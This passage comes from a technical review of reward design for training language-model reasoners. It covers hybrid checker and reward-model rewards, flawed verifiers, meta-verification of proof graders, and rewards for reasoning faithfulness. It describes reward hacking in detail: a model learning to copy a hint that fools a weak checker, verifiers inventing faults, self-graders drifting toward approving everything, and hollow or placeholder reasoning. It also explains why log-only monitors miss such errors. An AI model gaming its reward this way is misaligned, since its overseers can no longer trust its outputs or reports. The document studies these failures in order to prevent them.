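| Before reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 47.1 | 33.3 | 27.0 |
| Easy: reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 | 38.1 | 28.7 |
| Easy: checker | 58.3 | 57.1 | 37.6 | 30.3 |
| Easy: HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 | 40.1 | 32.6 |
| Hard: reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 | 35.4 | 30.9 |
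| Hard: checker | 47.4 | 54.2 | 34.6 | 27.8 |
| Hard: HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 | 41.0 | 34.6 |
| Mixture: reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 | 35.6 | 30.1 |
| Mixture: checker | 56.1 | 58.9 | 35.4 | 28.2 |
| Mixture: HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 | 40.2 | 33.2 |

HERO has the highest average in all twelve comparisons, which is better evidence than the gap in any single one. On the hard-to-verify training set, training with the checker alone made Qwen slightly less accurate on the checkable benchmarks. Most groups of sampled answers probably contained none that the checker accepted, so a checker-only reward gave GRPO little signal to learn from.

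HERO's most striking gain did not carry over to the second model, OctoThinker. After both models were trained on easy-to-verify problems, Qwen scored 73.2 percent on HardVerify-Math with HERO, 12 points higher than with the checker alone. OctoThinker scored 28.4 percent with HERO and 31.6 percent with the checker alone. OctoThinker's average on the hard tests was still higher with HERO, but only because of the textbook problems.

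Measurement noise is also larger than the reported precision implies. In Tao and colleagues' plot of MATH500 accuracy during training, HERO starts at 72.8 percent and the checker-only run at 69.2 percent, although both started from the same model. By step 300 they had reached 84.2 and 80.2 percent. HERO still led for most of the run, and it also earned more from the checker itself, with an average verdict of about 0.75 to 0.78 compared with 0.63. The soft score was therefore helping the policy find answers that the checker accepts.

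The reward-model figures may also be unreliable. The full results list a MATH500 accuracy of 79.6 percent for reward-model-only training on the hard set, but accuracy collapsed to zero in the separate run described above. The 79.6 percent figure presumably comes from earlier in training. The rows for the hard set and the mixture are also identical on all four checkable benchmarks, which looks like a copying error.

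A better checker can provide part of the same benefit. Tao and colleagues replaced the rule-based checker with a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and used its verdict as the only reward. After training on the mixture, the resulting model scored 63.3 percent on the hard tests, compared with 64.1 for HERO. After training on easy-to-verify problems, HERO led by more, 66.3 to 62.5 percent. A reward model ten times larger made little difference, raising accuracy by 0.8 points on the checkable benchmarks and lowering it by 1.8 on HardVerify-Math.

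### Grading the wrong answers

Tao and colleagues also tested which of the two bands matters more. They trained Qwen on the easy-to-verify problems with graded scores for right answers only, wrong answers only, both, or neither.

| Graded scores for | Checkable benchmarks | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Right answers only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
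| Both | 62.0 | 73.2 |

Grading wrong answers helped about twice as much as grading right ones. The difference is only about eight problems on HardVerify-Math, so the order could be due to chance, but it is plausible. When every answer in a group is wrong, the reward model provides the only information about which attempt came closest, whereas when every answer is right, the policy can already solve the problem and ranking the answers adds little.

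That information is useful only if the score tracks correctness. In the brevity experiments, short wrong answers were no closer to being right than long ones, so ranking them taught the policy to guess. AceMath's scores do track correctness. For each prompt in one training step, Tao and colleagues calculated the probability that a random right answer scores above a random wrong one. The median was 0.92 and the mean 0.79, where 0.5 is chance level. For 13.7 percent of prompts, it was between 0.4 and 0.6.

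This test needs prompts with both right and wrong answers, so it can't measure how well AceMath ranks responses when all of them are wrong, which is when its ranking has the most influence.

Grading wrong choices didn't help the judges in RM-NLHF, perhaps because a judge choosing between two responses rarely gets every attempt wrong.

### When the checker accepts wrong answers

HERO depends on the checker's acceptances being sound, as they were for math_verify on the 750 responses. Other checkers err in the opposite direction. A set of software tests, for example, may pass a program that fails on inputs the tests leave out. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a checker that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones as well. ("RLVR" stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training on a checker's verdicts.)

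Let p be the share of responses that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is

correct = p · (1 − q)

Training raises p and is indifferent to q. If p rises from 0.70 to 0.80 while q rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the reward improves but correct responses fall from 35 to 32 percent. In terms of rates of change, correctness falls whenever

p · (rate of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of p)

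The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained from more acceptances.

When does q grow? Moya and colleagues assume that training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate in very small steps. Let G, H and N stand for correct, accepted-but-wrong and rejected responses. For each group, let v be the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Then q grows exactly when

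(v_H − v_G) · (v_G − v_N) + q · |v_H − v_G|² > 0

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct responses to rejected ones also makes the policy favour accepted errors over correct responses. It can also be negative, which suppresses errors. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q because rewarded errors influence the next update.

In the simplest case, the policy has one response of each kind and a separate parameter for each. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so errors gain ground once they make up more than half of the accepted responses. In general, the threshold depends on how the model represents the responses. In a small simulation with exact gradients, correctness rose throughout when q started at 0.1, rose and then fell when q started at 0.3, and fell throughout when q started at 0.5.

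### A language model that learns to copy a hint

Moya and colleagues then tested Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, on a task with a deliberately weak checker. Each prompt gives six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair. For example, if 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 12, the input 112212 becomes 212112122112. The checker tests only the last two of the twelve output digits. The prompt also contains a hint that ends correctly but has errors earlier, such as 121212121212, so copying the hint earns full reward.

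Supervised training first taught the model three behaviours: solving the task, copying the hint and giving an answer with a wrong ending. GRPO then ran for 20 rounds, with 16 responses in each. On test prompts, acceptance rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent while correctness fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. This happened in all five repetitions. A second starting mixture, with fewer wrong endings, led to 98.8 percent acceptance and 0.5 percent correctness.

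The experiment has no soft score, so it shows that a selection signal can be hacked without one. But Moya and colleagues taught the model to copy hints before GRPO, and accepted errors already outnumbered correct responses in both starting models. We therefore can't infer from this result how often a policy would discover such a shortcut, or what would happen if correct responses were more common at the start.

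### Why training logs can't reveal the errors

In this setting, data from the checker cannot reveal its mistakes, however much is collected. The checker could give the same verdicts whether all the responses it accepts are correct or some are wrong. Training would then produce the same responses, rewards and updates in both cases, so a monitor that uses only the training log would reach the same conclusion in both and be wrong in one.

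The same reasoning applies to attempts to correct the policy. If the accepted responses that are correct in one world are wrong in another, and vice versa, then a change that removes errors in the first world removes correct responses in the second. Penalties that use only the policy and the checker, including a KL penalty, therefore can't guarantee an improvement in both.

These limits apply to guarantees that must hold whatever the truth is. A developer usually has more information than the checker's verdicts. For example, anyone who reads the responses in the digit task will notice the copied hints.

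The same argument applies to rationales. Suppose a response counts as correct only if it selects the right answer and explains it soundly. An accurate answer checker accepts every correct response, but it also accepts some that have the right answer and an unsound explanation. Moya and colleagues analyse this situation. We therefore can't tell from a log of right and wrong selections whether the explanations are sound. A soft score can help only to the extent that it carries information about soundness that the answer check lacks.

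### Correcting the policy with audits

Moya and colleagues obtain the missing information from audits, which reveal whether an accepted response is really correct. From the audited responses, they estimate the direction h in which accepted errors become more likely fastest. They also estimate g, the corresponding direction for acceptance. The correction moves the policy against

h − (g · h / |g|²) · g

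Subtracting the second part removes any component along g, so a small step along the correction leaves the acceptance rate unchanged. Every accepted response is either correct or an error, so with the acceptance rate fixed, if accepted errors fall, accepted correct responses rise by the same amount.

The table shows the results on test prompts as percentages. When only a quarter of accepted responses were audited, each error found was counted four times to keep the estimate correct on average.

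| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, all accepted responses audited | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| GRPO, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |
| GRPO, a quarter audited, overlap kept | 99.5 | 96.1 | 3.4 |

The method in the last row uses h without removing the overlap and does just as well in the end. Removing the overlap mainly made learning faster. With full auditing, correctness on a small set of calibration prompts after five rounds was 85.0 percent with the overlap removed and 65.6 percent with it kept.

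Success with full auditing is unsurprising. Correct responses are the accepted ones minus the errors, so g − h is the direction that raises correctness, and a developer who knows whether each accepted response is correct could use that as the reward. The result with partial auditing is more useful because it took an average of 72 audits per run, down from 293. Some of the improvement may come from extra training, since the corrections were at least as large as GRPO's own steps and continued when every response in a group was accepted and GRPO made no update.

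How a developer chooses which responses to audit also matters. In the language-model runs, every accepted response was equally likely to be audited. In simulations with a fixed set of audited responses, accepted errors stayed common when the set covered only a small fraction of those errors, because the correction had no direct information about the rest.

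## Graders of mathematical proofs that invent faults

HERO compares each response with a stored answer, which is impossible when the task is to prove a theorem. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a language model to grade proofs before training one to write them. The grader, called the verifier, reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof should get 1, a sound one with minor errors or missing details 0.5, and one with a fatal error or gap 0. The score corresponds to the selection, and the list of faults to the rationale.

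### A right score for the wrong reasons

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. The verifier's first reward was

R = format · (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)

The format term is 1 if the response contains certain set phrases and a score, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the expert gave it a 0. In one response, the verifier points out the division. In another, it objects to a sound induction. If both responses end with a score of 0, both earn the full reward, because the formula doesn't depend on the faults they name. Judges could likewise earn full reward for right choices with flawed critiques. A verifier can also earn a high reward by guessing. If the three scores were equally common, always answering 0.5 would earn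 an average reward of 0.67.

Invented faults do harm even when the score is right. On hard problems, the proof-writing model revises its proofs using the verifier's list of faults, so an invented fault can lead it to revise a correct step.

### Multiplying by a second opinion

The remedy is meta-verification, in which a second model grades the verifier's analysis. Mathematicians first graded a set of these analyses by hand, and Shao and colleagues trained the second model, the meta-verifier, to reproduce their grades. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis. If every listed fault is invalid, the grade is 0, and if only some are, it is 0.5. If all are valid, or the analysis lists none, the grade is 1, reduced to 0.5 if the analysis is badly expressed or its score doesn't fit the faults. The verifier's new reward was

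R = format · score · meta

where "score" is the closeness term from the first reward. The table compares this product with a plain average of the last two terms, for a proof that deserves a 0. The format is valid throughout.

| Verifier's response | Score term | Meta term | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 0, all faults real | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives 0, all faults invented | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
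| Gives 1, lists no faults | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gives 0.5, some faults real and some invented | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The last three responses have the same average score. The product is zero for any response that scores zero on either term, however high it scores on the other.

The third row follows from the meta-verifier's instructions, which exclude missed faults from its assessment. An analysis that reports no faults counts as reasonable even if the proof contains obvious errors. The meta term therefore penalizes invented faults, while missed ones are left to the score term. The score term doesn't penalize every missed fault, because an analysis that names one real fault serious enough to justify the score earns full reward even if it overlooks a worse one.

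Multiplying the verdict and explanation scores also has a drawback, because the explanation gets no credit when the verdict is wrong. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed this in *OmniVerifier-M1* for a model that decides whether an image matches a description and, if not, draws a box around the error. They prove that multiplying the scores weakens the part of the update that improves the boxes at least in proportion to verdict accuracy, so at 30 percent accuracy it has at most 30 percent of its full strength. Training verdicts and boxes as separate tasks raised accuracy from 66.1 to 66.8 percent for one model and from 67.1 to 68.0 percent for another. These gains are small, and the separate version also trained on extra copies of the mismatched images. Training the tasks separately also brings back the original loophole, because a correct verdict gets its full reward whatever the reason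 for it.

With the product as the reward, the average grade of the DeepSeek verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier gave those grades, and the verifier was trained to raise them, so the rise shows only that training improved the grade it targeted. Expert grades of the new analyses would be needed to show how many of the faults they still list are real. The average also includes analyses that list no faults, which normally get a 1. If these made up 40 percent of the analyses, the average for the rest would have risen from 0.75 to 0.93.

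### What the proof writer earns

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train the proof-writing model, the generator. They had noticed that when the generator assessed its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even when the verifier easily found errors. So they had it write a proof followed by a self-assessment in the verifier's format, and rewarded both:

R = format · (0.76 · proof score + 0.24 · score match · meta)

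The verifier supplies the proof score. The score match is 1 minus the gap between that score and the one the generator gives its own proof, and "meta" is the grade for the faults listed in the self-assessment. In the table, any fault the generator admits is real unless stated otherwise.

| Proof | Self-assessment | Proof part | Self-assessment part | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
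| Correct | Fatally flawed | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Minor errors | Minor errors | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | Correct | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed, all faults invented | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A flawed proof earns more reward when the generator reports the flaw, and a correct proof earns more than any flawed one. The generator therefore earns the most reward by fixing flaws before it finishes and reporting any it can't fix.

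The generator has less incentive to admit faults when they are hard to find. Suppose a proof is either correct, with probability p, or fatally flawed, and the generator names real faults in a flawed proof with probability q. Calling the proof correct scores 0.24 · p on average from the second part, and calling it flawed scores 0.24 · (1 − p) · q. If q is 1, calling it correct scores higher only when p is above a half. If q is 0.5, calling it correct scores higher whenever p is above a third, so the generator does better by calling many proofs correct even when they are probably flawed.

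An empty proof, by contrast, has an obvious fault, so it reliably earns 0.24. A serious attempt at a very hard problem, with p at 0.05 and q at 0.5, averages only 0.15. *V₁* (2026), which trains one model both to write solutions and to judge pairs of them, describes a similar collapse. If the judging task includes pairs in which both solutions are wrong, the model may start to write empty solutions because they are easy to judge. Shao and colleagues report no such collapse, and on problems that the generator can sometimes solve, the 0.76 for a correct proof should make a serious attempt more rewarding than an empty proof.

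Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, adopted most of this reward design but set the two weights to 1 and 0, which removes the self-assessment part. Their system still reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). However, the system relied on separate verification, and they report no comparison with the original weights, so the result shows only that a strong system can reach that threshold without the self-assessment reward.

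The best evidence for the DeepSeek models comes from mathematicians who graded the final proofs. With many rounds of revision, the system fully solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Each proof of a solved problem passed all 64 verification attempts, and on the unsolved problems the generator usually identified real faults in its proofs. These results test the whole system, so they can't show how much meta-verification contributed.

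### Checking the meta-verifier

The meta-verifier is also a trained model, and the verifier learns whatever raises the grades the meta-verifier gives it. A third model could check the meta-verifier, and so on. Shao and colleagues stop at two because they consider reviewing a listed fault easier than finding one, and say that models need fewer examples to learn it. Their instructions don't require the meta-verifier to solve the problem or judge the whole proof.

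An easier task can still be gamed. Most proofs leave out some detail, so when a proof deserves a 0.5, the verifier could name a harmless omission, miss the real error and still earn full reward. Drift is also a risk because the experts graded analyses from the first version of the verifier. RM-NLHF's frozen scorer lost accuracy as the judge's critiques changed. Shao and colleagues don't report either problem.

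In their last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the human labellers entirely with models. The verifier analysed each new proof many times. Several meta-verifications then checked each analysis that reported a fault, and a vote among them decided whether the analysis stood. If enough of the lowest-scoring analyses survived the vote, the proof got that lowest score. If no reported fault survived, it got a 1. Shao and colleagues discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. They say the labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figure.

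Repeating a check helps if the attempts fail independently. A verifier that spots an error 20 percent of the time would spot it at least once in 16 attempts 97 percent of the time. But if it can't recognise the error at all, more attempts add nothing. At IMO 2026, Moshkov and colleagues' verifiers gave their system about 32 points out of 42, while the official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from two problems on which the official graders awarded one point each. A separate jury of models made the same overestimate, which Moshkov and colleagues attribute to a shared blind spot. The overestimate is small, and part of it may come from converting a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1 into points.

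Results are much worse when a model grades itself while it trains. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a model that both wrote and scored responses drifted towards approving everything, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by about 19 points in 400 steps. Because the model graded itself, it could raise its reward by becoming more lenient as well as by changing its responses. DeepSeekMath-V2 avoids the most direct form of this problem by training the verifier and the generator in turn.

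### Is a fault easier to check than to find?

Earlier in 2025, Wen, Lou and colleagues tested a similar idea on people in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. Participants answered exam questions, reviewed two other people's answers, or reviewed two such reviews. On a mathematics exam, they chose the right option 66, 83 and 91 percent of the time, respectively. However, later reviewers benefit from more accumulated work. Compared with majority votes among reviews of answers that took the same total effort, reviews of reviews led by only 4 points in mathematics and by between 0 and 2.6 points on four other exams. Each exam had 64 questions, so even the 4-point lead is less than three questions. Most models they tested gained little from reviewing reviews, but those models are far weaker than current ones.

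In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark the errors in 888 model-written proofs, which eleven models then judged. On average, the share of invalid proofs the models rejected fell by 12.3 percentage points when their reasons also had to agree with the experts', so models still often reject invalid proofs for the wrong reasons.

To compare the reasons, Kong and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as a meta-verifier and gave it the expert's analysis. Its grades agreed with human grades 96.7 percent of the time. When the same model judged proofs unaided, it rejected only 39 percent of the invalid ones. Checking the reasons given for a verdict can therefore be far easier than finding the faults in a proof, at least when the checker has an expert's analysis to compare against, which DeepSeek's meta-verifier does not.

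Kong and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier, using this meta-verifier to supply the reward. The trained verifier rejected 72.1 percent of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3 percent after training on verdicts alone, and accepted slightly more valid ones. Rewarding sound reasons seems to have improved the verdicts too, although it did not in DeepSeekMath-V2. But the test set had only 94 proofs, so the gain is fewer than five proofs.

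A detailed marking scheme may make a meta-verifier unnecessary for training a proof writer. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a grader that followed a separate scheme for each problem. An experienced evaluator read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign that the model was exploiting the automated grader used for testing. A different model supplied the reward, so the check is weaker evidence about hacking during training. The model had also begun by imitating proofs from DeepSeekMath-V2.

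Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, replaced the expert with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs exactly. A language model writes each step of a proof in both prose and Lean's formal language. Steps before the first one that Lean rejects count as correct, and the rest as incorrect. A verifier then learns to label the prose steps, with the reward

R = 0.7 · (share of correct steps labelled correct × share of incorrect steps labelled incorrect) + 0.3 · verdict

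This formula applies to proofs that contain an error. The verdict term is 1 if the verifier's overall verdict is right. The product gives no credit for simply calling every step correct. If the last two of six steps are wrong, a verifier that does this labels all of the correct steps accurately and none of the wrong ones, so the product of the two shares is 0, while their average would be 0.5. The trained verifier labelled every step correctly in 74.7 percent of held-out proofs, compared with 60.3 percent for one trained on the human labels of PRM800K. It also did better on three of four outside benchmarks.

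Lean's verdicts on the formal version of a step are exact, but it also rejects sound steps when that version is badly written. The labels therefore depend on a second language model's judgement of which failures are real mathematical errors. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had another model audit 60 steps from the two most common classes of mathematical error, and it judged 26 of them sound.

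## Rewards for the validity and structure of written reasoning

Lean can reject a faulty step in a formal proof, but language models mostly write their reasoning in ordinary prose, so a reward for it has to rely on indirect signs of quality. A correct answer is one such sign, but it can follow from faulty reasoning, as a solution printed in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) shows. A model trained only on correctness had to find the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. It described the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, and calculated the correct area of 4.5, but the region is a square with diagonals of length 3.

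This reasoning isn't valid, because its steps don't follow from the question. The answer may still have depended on it, since 4.5 appears only after the multiplication. The text would also somewhat resemble a reference solution, which would mention the same lines, crossing point and area. Validity, causal use and similarity are therefore separate properties, and rewarding one need not improve the others. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, by Yuan, Mang and colleagues, describes a related fault, an abrupt jump to the right answer with no valid derivation before it, and links such jumps to answers the model recalls.

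### Measuring causal use and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues define two measures. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) tests whether the model's answer depends on its reasoning. A program cuts the reasoning after its first k tokens, makes the model answer immediately, and records the probability p_k of the answer that the model originally gave. If p_T is the probability after all T tokens, then

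CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 at every cut, CIR is 0, because the answer was already that likely before any reasoning. If the probability is 0.1 throughout the first half and 0.9 afterwards, each early cut contributes 0.37 (with natural logarithms) and CIR is about 0.18.

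Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) tests whether the reasoning is complete enough for someone else to follow. A program deletes the answer from the text, then GPT-4o mini works out an answer twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. Neither measure requires the reasoning to be correct.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, rewarding only correctness. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17, and CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. A Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

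A low CIR isn't necessarily a fault, because some tasks may not need written reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, models trained to answer directly were on average about 5 points more accurate than those trained to reason first, but on the other tasks they were 18 points less accurate. On hard competition mathematics, correctness-only training raised accuracy from 11 to 56 percent, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The solution with the wrong triangle comes from the end of that run, so large gains in both measures don't rule out invalid reasoning.

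Supervised training on 64 solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning helped on eight tasks where CIR and SR had both been near zero. CIR ended at about 0.4 and SR at about 0.65, compared with about 0.05 and below 0.1 without the solutions.

### CIR and SR as rewards

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues then added each measure to the reward:

R = correct + α · SR  or  R = correct + β · CIR

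Weights of 1 gave the best results. The reward has no gate, so with α = 1 a wrong answer with self-contained reasoning earns as much as a right answer with vague reasoning. Similar equal sums ruined accuracy in the brevity experiments, but here final accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training. Three further runs with β = 0.8 confirmed this for CIR, although accuracy rose more slowly at first. Raising one measure generally raised the other. Perhaps these rewards did little harm because, unlike writing only nine tokens, writing out calculations helps a model solve problems.

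A model can raise its SR by copying the question into its reasoning, because GPT-4o mini then sees the question both times and its answers tend to agree. The researchers therefore measured a stricter version of SR, which also deletes any paraphrase of the question. This stricter score still rose during training, so copying doesn't explain the whole gain.

This check covers only one trick, and the printed samples still contain invalid reasoning. One task asks for the minimum number of swaps needed to make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The CIR-trained model listed dozens of numbers with no visible connection to the string and answered 557. The SR-trained model counted ten swaps for each of two patterns, then answered −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps". A judge model found that the reasoning had more concrete steps and explicit calculations after training with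 these rewards, but these two samples contain calculations and still don't make sense.

### A less favourable retest

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, tested both measures as rewards on another model, Gemma-3-4B. They trained it on 12,000 logic and number-grid problems and paid the extra reward only for right answers. They also proposed a reward of their own, which shuffles the lines of the reasoning:

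F = log-probability of the answer after the original reasoning − average log-probability after shuffled versions

A frozen copy of the starting model supplies the probabilities. The content of each line stays the same, so a large F suggests that the order of the argument matters. (Sound reasoning that checks four options one by one would score low, since its order hardly matters.)

The table shows results on five unseen tasks, in percent. An 8-billion-parameter judge model classified the reasoning as correct or incorrect. The last column is the second divided by the first.

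| Reward | Right answer | Right answer and correct reasoning | Share of right answers with correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 36.0 | 15.3 | 42.5 |
| Correctness only | 44.2 | 18.8 | 42.5 |
| Correctness and CIR | 34.0 | 14.3 | 42.1 |
| Correctness and SR | 40.9 | 15.3 | 37.4 |
| Correctness and shuffling | 45.8 | 19.4 | 42.4 |

None of these rewards made a right answer more likely to have correct reasoning behind it, with one exception. Shuffling generally increased the number of correctly reasoned solutions only because it increased the number of right answers. But on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, 51 percent of right answers had correct reasoning after training with shuffling, compared with 46 percent after correctness-only training.

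The CIR reward cut the average length of the reasoning from 1,890 tokens, under correctness alone, to 316, and the share of steps containing useful information from 52 percent to 31 percent. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that when reasoning carries little information, the answer is close to a guess and changes easily wherever the text is cut, which raises CIR. But when training used only the number-grid problems, the CIR reward gave 43.4 percent accuracy on the unseen tasks, compared with 39.2 percent for correctness alone.

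The advantage of shuffling is also uncertain. In the main test of 500 questions, shuffling scored 46.8 percent and correctness-only training scored 41.8 percent, but on 2,500 questions the scores were 44.9 and 43.6 percent.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found a different weakness in rewards based on cutting the reasoning short. Their model follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. The reward was

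R = correct · (1 + 0.3 · dep)

where dep is 1 if the decision changes when a program cuts off the reasoning partway. The bonus improved neither the decisions nor the model's dependence on its reasoning beyond the variation between repeated runs.

A control with filler text suggests why. Replacing the removed reasoning with neutral text of the same length changed even more decisions than removing it alone. Without its usual reasoning, this model tends to speak almost every time, so any disruption changes its behaviour. The bonus could therefore reward the presence of a reasoning passage regardless of its content. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to the original ones, so the content had some influence, but dep didn't isolate that influence.

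Requiring both a right answer and consistent reasoning doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) used such a reward to train a model on questions about images, and some prompts included a correct caption or line of reasoning. The model learned to just follow these aids, which earned full reward without teaching it to recognise misleading ones.

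### Scoring the structure of an argument

A reward can also ignore the answer's dependence on the reasoning and score how the text is organised. Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a classifier to label the role of each sentence, such as claim, evidence, supporting principle, expression of doubt or self-check. Their score is

TRACE = 0.7 · V + 0.3 · C

V measures how closely each sentence's labels match a list of approved roles and combinations. C depends on the transitions between neighbouring sentences:

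C = ½ · ( (good transitions − bad transitions) / all transitions + 1 )

Moving from a supporting principle to a claim is good, for example, and moving from one expression of doubt to another is bad.

Under these rules, a claim followed by one sentence of support scores a perfect 1. Suppose a longer solution gives a reason, draws a conclusion, checks it, cites a principle and concludes again. The self-check isn't an approved role on its own, so V is 4/5. Three of the four transitions are good and one is neutral, so C is 0.875 and the total is 0.82. The shorter text therefore scores higher, whether or not its claim is true.

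Kim and Yang saw this preference when they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on the training split of GSM8K, which has about 7,500 school-level word problems. With TRACE as the only reward, responses collapsed to a single claim with minimal evidence and no expressions of doubt. Adding a reward for length produced well-structured reasoning that was factually irrelevant to the problem. Adding a third reward for correctness reduced both faults, though Kim and Yang give no figures for how often either occurred.

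The full reward was

R = 2 · correct + TRACE + (2/π) · arctan(0.2 · number of sentences)

The length term is 0.24 for two sentences and 0.92 for forty. Neither soft term can exceed 1, so a right answer always outranks a wrong one to the same question. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

| Reward | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 74.75 | 55.80 |
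| Correctness and length | 77.86 | 57.93 |
| Correctness, length and TRACE | 84.69 | 59.90 |

The gain on GSM8K is too large to be sampling error in the test questions, but it could still be luck in training, because the comparison used single runs. The two-point gain on ARC-Challenge could easily be chance. These results show that a structure score can help a model find right answers when correctness dominates the reward. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the model's reasoning became more valid.

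Kim and Yang also report a correlation of 0.74 between average TRACE scores and accuracy, based on 26,320 responses from seven models on 39 benchmarks. However, they chose the good and bad transitions by searching for the set that correlated best with benchmark accuracy, which probably inflates the figure. GRPO also needs scores that distinguish between responses to the same question, and a correlation between benchmark averages is weak evidence that TRACE scores do this. In mathematics and logic, right answers scored only 0.057 higher than wrong ones on average.

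### From machine-checked steps to judged criteria

*Rubric as Reward*, an ICLR 2026 paper on logical reasoning, splits the reward into five criteria. A program can check whether the answer is correct, whether the format is right, and whether each step is valid according to Z3, a solver that tests whether a formal statement follows from others. The other two criteria, use of the premises and completeness of the reasoning, require judgement.

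The paper compares five reward conditions on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 166 hard logic questions. Separately weighted, machine-checked criteria gave the highest accuracy, 51.8 percent, but this was 6.6 points above the baseline, a gain of only 11 questions. They also did better than the same signals combined into a single score. However, GRPO normally uses the total reward, so splitting up a score should matter only if it changes how much each part counts.

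Conditions with almost the same accuracy differed considerably in reasoning quality. Training raised scores on the machine-checked criteria but lowered them on the judged ones, which the paper calls an "optimization tax". A developer who tracked only accuracy and valid steps would have missed this decline.

*Logic-Verified GRPO* gives partial credit for each step that Z3 accepts, and tests the same model on the same two sources of questions. Overall accuracy rose by 8 to 10 points with either this reward or a reward for the answer alone. The results differed on questions where the premises don't determine an answer, so the correct response is "unknown". Accuracy on these was 41.7 percent before training, 38.9 percent after answer-only training and 55.6 percent after training with step checking. All three percentages are consistent with a set of 36 questions, so the gap between the two rewards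 may be only six answers.

Even a sound solver checks only what the model submits to it. *VeriLogic* (2026) rewards proofs that a program accepts and agreement between those proofs and the final answer. It doesn't check every sentence of the accompanying prose, so a valid formal proof may appear beside an invalid explanation. An answer of "unknown" earns no proof reward.

Judged criteria have the opposite weakness, since a judge can read the prose but may be too lenient. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that scores from a marking scheme often reward visible effort, such as rechecking a step, so a model can raise its score without improving its answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that large gains awarded by weak judges on medical and science questions disappeared when stronger judges marked the same work. For example, the weak judges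 gave credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion or for points a response only implied. Stronger judges reduced the problem but couldn't penalise faults the marking scheme left out.

### Explanations and the real causes of an answer

Valid reasoning can still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer, so an accurate record of a mistake is faithful. A reward model that receives only the response can't determine whether the explanation is faithful.

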